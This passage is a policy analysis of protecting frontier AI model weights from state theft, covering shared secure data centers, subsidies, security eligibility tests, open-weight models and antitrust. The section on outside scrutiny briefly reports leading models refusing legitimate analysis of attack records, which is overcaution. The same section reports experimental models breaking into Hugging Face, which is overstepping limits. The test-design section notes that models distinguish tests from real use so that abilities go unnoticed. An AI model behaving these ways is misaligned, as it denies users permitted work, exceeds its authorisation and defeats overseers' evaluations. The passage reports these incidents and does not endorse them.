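With five developers and a fixed cost of $500 million, sharing saves $2 billion a year. If each theft does $10 billion of damage, the shared site can be up to four percentage points riskier and still be worthwhile. If each theft does $100 billion of damage, the limit is 0.4 points. The more dangerous the models become, the less the savings matter and the stronger the shared site has to be. (All the numbers are illustrative.)

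A shared site might well be more secure, because its users can pool their money. If its five users each contributed $200 million a year, they could spend $1 billion on fixed security costs, twice what each would have spent alone. However, a state would also try harder to get into a site that held five frontier models.

The formula treats the fifth stolen model as no less harmful than the first. As with a shared cloud provider, sharing looks better if a thief needs only one model, and worse if an attacker wants sabotage.

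Separate enclaves inside the building would limit the damage from a break-in. If the site has a 3% chance of a break-in each year and every break-in exposes all five models, the attacking state steals an average of 0.15 models a year. If two-thirds of break-ins reach only one developer's enclave and the rest still expose all five models, the average falls to 0.07. The enclaves would need separate staff and encryption keys, which would reduce the savings from sharing a site.

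Developers could instead share the design but each build their own sites. A flaw in the design would affect all of them, but a thief would still have to break into each site separately. This makes the research and tools in Nevo's plan attractive even to someone who thinks a shared data center is too risky.

### Who gets in, and when

A government site would probably have too little capacity for everyone who wanted to use it. If five developers each needed the whole site for a three-month training run, each would get one turn every 15 months. A developer that had just missed its turn could fall far behind rivals with their own data centers. Agencies might also claim priority for their own work, especially in a crisis.

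Auctioning computing time would favor the richest developers. Dividing the 750-megawatt site equally would give each developer in the example 150 megawatts, which may be too little for a frontier training run. Officials could choose the most promising projects, as public research programs often do, but they would then be deciding which companies got to compete.

A government could easily use that power for political ends. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it acted within days and without publishing its criteria, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A government that owned the data center could stop a developer's training by refusing it entry, or could admit it on conditions unrelated to security. Published admission rules, long leases and a right of appeal would reduce this risk, although a government could still override them by claiming an emergency.

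Foreign developers would have particular reason to worry. A French company such as Mistral might not get into an American SL5 site, or might have to limit its dealings with other countries to get in. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates agreed to limit its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. A European site would give Mistral another option but would still depend on imported chips.

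### Would the subsidy go to the leaders?

A $30 billion site whose equipment lasted five years would cost $6 billion a year, before electricity and staff. If the government charged users half of that, the subsidy would be $3 billion a year. If the five developers in the example used the site in proportion to their computing budgets, each large developer would receive about $740 million of the subsidy and the small one about $37 million. Most of the money would therefore go to companies that can raise it themselves.

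Private investment at Paducah shows that chips and electricity don't need this subsidy. The case for subsidizing security is stronger, because a developer bears only part of the harm from a theft. Paying the fixed cost of security would also help small developers most in proportion to their budgets.

Incumbents could still benefit more than smaller developers if they found it easier to gain access. In the Genesis Mission, companies contribute in the hope of earning revenue later (Host, 2026, *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*). A large company can afford to work this way for years, but a startup may need to be paid right away. Large developers also have more staff to deal with agencies and would probably help design the site, as they helped design the draft SL5 standard.

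Admission rules could unintentionally exclude entrants. A site open only to companies that already had a frontier model would be useless to a company trying to train its first. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a voluntary arrangement in which developers can ask whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model." A secure data center could use a similar process to admit developers before they finished training. But to protect a model from the start of training, it would have to admit developers based on their plans and reserve capacity for companies that might never produce a frontier model.

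## Should only developers that pass a security test train frontier models?

Free services and shared data centers make security cheaper, but a developer can still turn them down. An eligibility test would take away that choice by requiring developers to show adequate security before training a frontier model. The bills now before Congress deal mostly with testing and releasing models. An eligibility test would apply months earlier and could stop a company from starting at all.

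### The weakest developer sets the risk

Most laws punish companies after they do harm. That works badly for stolen weights, because nobody can take the copy back and most of the damage falls on people other than the developer. Fines may also fail to deter a careless developer. For example, a startup with no revenue would pay nothing under the revenue-based cap on fines that Mitch and colleagues suggested.

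Another reason to check in advance is that one developer's weak security can undo the protection provided by the others. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island whose residents each build a section of the sea wall. The water comes in at the lowest section, so raising the highest one protects nobody. Frontier developers are in a similar position if their models are equally good, since a state needs to steal only one.

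Suppose there are five such developers. Four of them each have a 2% chance per year of losing their model to a state, and the fifth, which is careless, has a 30% chance. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.70, or about 35%. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

| Change | Yearly chance that a state steals at least one model |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
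| The four careful developers halve their risk to 1% | 33% |
| The careless developer improves to 2% | 9.6% |
| The careless developer stops training | 7.8% |
| Only two careful developers remain | 4.0% |

Most of the risk comes from the one careless developer, so better security at the four careful ones achieves very little. Bringing the careless developer up to the others' standard reduces the risk nearly as much as excluding it. This is a stronger reason to make weak developers improve than to have fewer developers, and a government could get most of the benefit by helping to pay for the improvement. Exclusion is mainly useful for developers that can't or won't improve.

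A state that lost its easiest target would also put more effort into the others. If that raised the risk at each of the four from 2% to 5%, the total would be 18.5%, still about half of the original 35%. Excluding the fifth developer would no longer reduce the total if the risk at each of the others rose above about 10%.

There is also a practical case for fewer sites. If there are only enough security specialists to protect three sites properly, a fourth site has to take people from the other three.

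A rule that covered all developers would also address Anthropic's worry about falling behind if it alone committed to SL4, at least relative to competitors in the same country.

### From Senate testimony to "de facto" licensing

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, cites early support from prominent figures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate that the company supported licensing requirements like those common in other high-risk fields. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, wanted "certain guarantees of security" before companies released their models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licenses that depended on risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting, none of which refers specifically to theft.

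In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) extended the idea from releasing models to training them, because someone could steal a model before its release, and because developers use models internally first and may never release some of them. A license to develop frontier models could therefore require enough security to prevent theft, along with a risk assessment before each new training run. American law already has similar rules. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and most people who hold dangerous pathogens must register with the government, pass a security assessment and accept inspections.

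They also said that licensing would be justified only for the most dangerous AI work, and that applying it to the models of 2023 could have been excessive. They wanted governments to subsidize small developers' compliance costs. They warned that even an expert regulator could increase incumbents' power, and said the rules should be designed to counter this.

Others wanted to go much further and concentrate frontier development in one project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that startups couldn't be trusted to secure superintelligence and predicted a government-led project by 2027 or 2028. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. The research group Forethought disagreed in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It found that centralizing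 would have an uncertain effect on security, and it considered the concentration of power a stronger reason not to do it.

The White House order of June 2026 does not require developers to get a license. The director of the NSA decides which models it covers, and developers can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a covered model with other partners. The administration originally planned for 90 days but shortened the period after concerns about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

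In practice, this may be similar to a license. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered, because the administration hadn't published it. The order's benchmarks also test a model's hacking ability, not its protection against theft.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) comes closer to an eligibility test. It proposes sorting models into hazard levels, as the government does with nuclear facilities, and placing federal examiners inside the leading developers. The examiners would check each developer's protection against theft while it was still building the model.

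Laboratory leaders have also asked for rules, though not this one. In late November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits on AI's capabilities, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five principles for legislation and warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that his proposals had met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

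### What a short list of developers would put at risk

Altman and Brockman's OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, says competition "helps prevent a concentration of power." Limiting training to developers that pass a security test could weaken that protection for a technology that affects almost every industry and the military.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes an extreme version of this danger. Someone trying to seize power normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom will refuse. Advanced AI could replace many of them, and the danger is greatest if a small group has exclusive access to the best systems. If several independent developers had comparable systems, those not involved in a coup could use theirs to detect or resist it. Poor security is also dangerous, because an intruder could make a model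 secretly loyal to someone. A security test would therefore reduce the risk of a coup by requiring better security, but increase it by excluding some developers.

Allowing fewer developers to train frontier models could also slow safety research. Hirshleifer's article describes "best-shot" problems as well, in which only the most successful effort counts. Suppose each developer has a 30% chance per year of finding a fix for a serious flaw that all frontier models share. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 83% with five developers and 51% with two. The chance of at least one theft rises with the number of developers by the same formula. The benefit depends on the successful developer sharing what it learns, which competitors don't always do.

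The requirement could also reduce outside scrutiny. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan argues that closed laboratories design their own safety tests and grade the results, and most independent researchers can't inspect the weights to check. Kostanyan works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and would benefit if policymakers agreed, but his article gives a useful example. After OpenAI's experimental models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, leading proprietary models refused to analyze the records of the attack because their safeguards misclassified the work as hacking. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

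Incumbents would probably help write the test. In August 2026, the White House previewed its review framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organizations then asked for the framework to be published, arguing that the secrecy entrenched the biggest laboratories (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). That framework is voluntary, but if a company had to pass a test to train its model, knowing the criteria early could give it months more to prepare.

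Antitrust law offers little protection against this. If five equal developers became two through mergers, the HHI would rise from 2,000 to 5,000. American authorities presume a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 to a level above 1,800. An eligibility test could concentrate the market just as much without a merger for them to challenge. In the 1965 coal mining case, the Supreme Court also held that companies may jointly lobby the government even if they hope to hurt their competitors. The leading developers would have a much weaker legal position if they ran the test themselves and persuaded chipmakers not to supply anyone who failed.

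If fewer projects trained frontier models, each would also be a more valuable target. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that an American Manhattan Project for AI would be hard to hide and could provoke China to sabotage it. A single project, like a shared cloud provider, gives thieves fewer targets but lets a saboteur do more damage in one attack.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), object to restricting powerful AI to a few organizations. They argue that such restrictions are hard to enforce, increase market concentration and leave society dependent on a few points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use them. Their argument is strong when the threat is criminals, who will get capable models sooner or later, but weaker when a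 state steals a model to speed up its own weapons research, because the victims may not know what to defend against.

### Would exclusion keep the models out of reach?

An American test would apply only to developers under American law. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, reports that Kimi K3, an open model released by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI in July 2026, ranked third on a widely used index of model capability, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

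In a November 2026 report on American companies' use of Chinese models, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party rejected the assumption that these models were safely six months behind, especially in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

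American companies already depend on such models. Airbnb uses one from Alibaba to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither had paid the Chinese developers. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of the models would take six months.

These models limit what an eligibility test can achieve. In the five-developer example, excluding the careless one lowered the yearly chance of theft by about 28 percentage points. If a state could download an equally good model six months later, each theft would put it ahead by at most six months, so the exclusion would prevent an average gain of at most about 1.7 months per year. With a two-month gap, the figure would be about 0.6. Even a short lead could matter in a crisis, and the gap may be larger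 for models that developers haven't released. But the benefit is much smaller than it would be if nobody else could build a comparable model.

The committees also found that Chinese developers had used fake accounts to collect answers from American models and train their own models on those answers. This copying, called distillation, works through the public service, so a developer could protect its weights even from state attackers and still lose some of its advantage. A test that covered only weight security would not assess a developer's defenses against distillation.

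Excluding American developers could even increase dependence on China. The committees found that the United States had no open-weight alternative with the price and performance that companies wanted. If the test stopped a small American developer from offering one, its potential customers might choose a Chinese model instead. Just Security published a similar argument that shutting down American open-weight development would spread Chinese models around the world without slowing China's progress.

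But Chinese models wouldn't fully protect customers from the market power of the developers that passed. Taboga argues that even when comparable weights are freely available, incumbents can rely on their distribution, bundled products, private data and customers' trust. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3 because it couldn't meet demand. Kimi K3 was also only 29% cheaper to run through the capability index than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and less than half as fast. Companies that can't use Chinese models, such as defense contractors with sensitive work, would have even fewer alternatives.

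### Developers that publish their weights

An eligibility test is poorly suited to open-weight models. A thief who stole the weights before publication could gain a few months' head start, but once they are published, anyone can download them, including the states that the test was supposed to keep out.

Suppose an open-weight developer spends $1 billion a year on computing and publishes each model four months after finishing it. If SL5 has a fixed cost of $500 million a year, the developer would spend half as much on security as on computing, to protect models it would soon publish. Few investors would fund that, so a strict test would probably end open-weight development at the frontier even if the law never mentioned open weights.

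If the law exempted developers that planned to publish their model weights, it could bar one company from training a model because a spy might copy it, but let a competitor train the same model and publish it for anyone to download, including spies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes this problem in a US export rule from January 2025, which restricted some closed model weights but excluded published ones. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

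Lawmakers could instead decide separately whether a model is safe to publish. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) looks for options between fully open and fully closed models, because developers can't recall published weights and users can get around the safeguards. One option is to let developers publish a model that adds little to what people can already download. If a model is much more dangerous than those already available, its developer would have to protect it and could offer access only through a monitored service. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, in Tech Policy Press, takes a compatible position. It opposes both banning open models and exempting them from duties to reduce risk.

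Economists and companies disagree about how much would be lost if fewer developers published their models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has argued that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier development. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* replies that this misunderstands how markets create value, and favors a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organizations have warned the government against broad restrictions on open models. Companies on both sides have money at stake, since OpenAI competes with free models and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs them.

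### How a test could work

A test of security has to come before training, when the developer doesn't yet know exactly what the model will be able to do. A workable process would therefore have several stages:

1. The developer tells the regulator how much computing it plans to use, what abilities it expects and where it will train. The regulator sets a security level.
2. Inspectors check the buildings, hardware and staff rules, and testers try to break in.
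3. During training, evaluators test intermediate copies of the model. Developers already save such copies, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested assessing them.
4. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer moves it to a more secure site or stops training until it can.
5. Inspectors return every year, before each major training run and after any large change to the site or its suppliers.

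Evaluators at the third stage could easily underestimate the model's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. The regulator should therefore also consider how much computing went into the model and how well similar models have performed.

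Failed break-in attempts can't prove that a site is secure against a state. If ten independent attempts all fail, the testers can be 95% confident only that each attempt had less than about a 26% chance of success. To show that the chance is below 2%, they would need about 149 failures in a row. A foreign intelligence service could also use methods that the testers don't know. Inspectors would therefore also have to judge the site's design, which would give them considerable discretion.

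Setting the passing level would be harder still. If OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, as reported, both would fail a test that required SL4. The government could stop frontier training until somebody passed, or give every developer a few years to improve. The easiest choice politically would be to lower the requirement to the level the leaders already meet. That would be the worst outcome for both security and competition, since the test could exclude new developers without protecting models from state attackers.

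Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raises a related question about proposals to evaluate internal models, asking who sets the criteria and who decides that a model is safe enough. Government examiners have an advantage in judging security because they have access to classified information about foreign spies. But examiners who work inside one company for years may come to share its views, or hope for a job there. Anderljung and colleagues suggest rotating regulators between roles, making former regulators wait before they join the industry, and involving many different groups in writing the rules. Governments would have to pay enough to hire examiners who could otherwise work for the developers.

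Mistakes are likely enough that developers would need a way to appeal. If the test wrongly failed a secure developer 10% of the time, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of five secure developers failed in a given year. An incumbent could sell its older models while it appealed, but an entrant spending $100 million a month might run out of money before its appeal was decided.

The law could require written reasons and a decision on any appeal within, say, 30 days. An independent panel with security clearances could review any secret evidence. Meanwhile, the developer could continue training in a facility that had already passed. Automatic approval after a missed deadline would be faster, but a slow regulator would then approve unsafe sites.

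### Leaving room for entrants

The details of the test would largely determine how much it entrenched the leading developers. Three kinds of provision could limit this entrenchment, and they would work better together.

| Provision | Benefit to an entrant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger based on capability | Can train less dangerous models without a pass | Capability is uncertain before training |
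| Rented certified facility | Avoids building a secure site | Depends on the facility's owner |
| Access duties on developers that pass | Can build on their models | Wider access makes copying easier |

A capability trigger could be set just above the best model that anyone can download, like the exemption in Europe's code. It would then rise automatically as open-weight models improved. An entrant could train a model as good as the best open one, show it to investors and raise the money for security before going further. This would partly solve the problem of paying for a secure site before having anything to sell. The regulator would need to exclude open models that were too dangerous to have been released, or one reckless release would raise the trigger for every developer.

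If developers rented facilities, the site's owner would pass the physical part of the test once, and each developer would need to show only that its own staff, code and access rules were secure. In the earlier example, renting more than halved a small developer's security bill. But the owner could then decide who got to train, and that owner might be a hyperscaler with a stake in a competitor. Certified providers would therefore need to reserve some capacity for newcomers and charge them the same prices as everyone else. A government facility could serve as a backup.

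Developers that passed would have access duties. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues for using the kinds of rules long applied to railroads and utilities, such as a duty to serve all customers on equal terms. A developer that passed might have to sell access to its competitors, let independent researchers study its models, and drop contract terms that stop customers from building competing models. These duties would conflict with efforts to prevent distillation, since a competitor with generous access could copy some of the model's abilities. Checking customers' identities and limiting unusually large-scale collection of answers would help, but would also burden honest startups.

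None of these duties would help much if a developer used its best model only for internal research, because its competitors would have nothing to buy. The government might require the developer to let outside safety researchers study such a model inside the secure site, and to report who was using it and for what. These requirements would preserve some scrutiny, but they would not preserve competition.

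Congress could also make the test expire after five years unless lawmakers vote to renew it. In the meantime, the regulator could publish how many developers applied, failed, withdrew or moved abroad, and what compliance cost them. Similar figures would have helped the Pentagon judge the complaints about CMMC.
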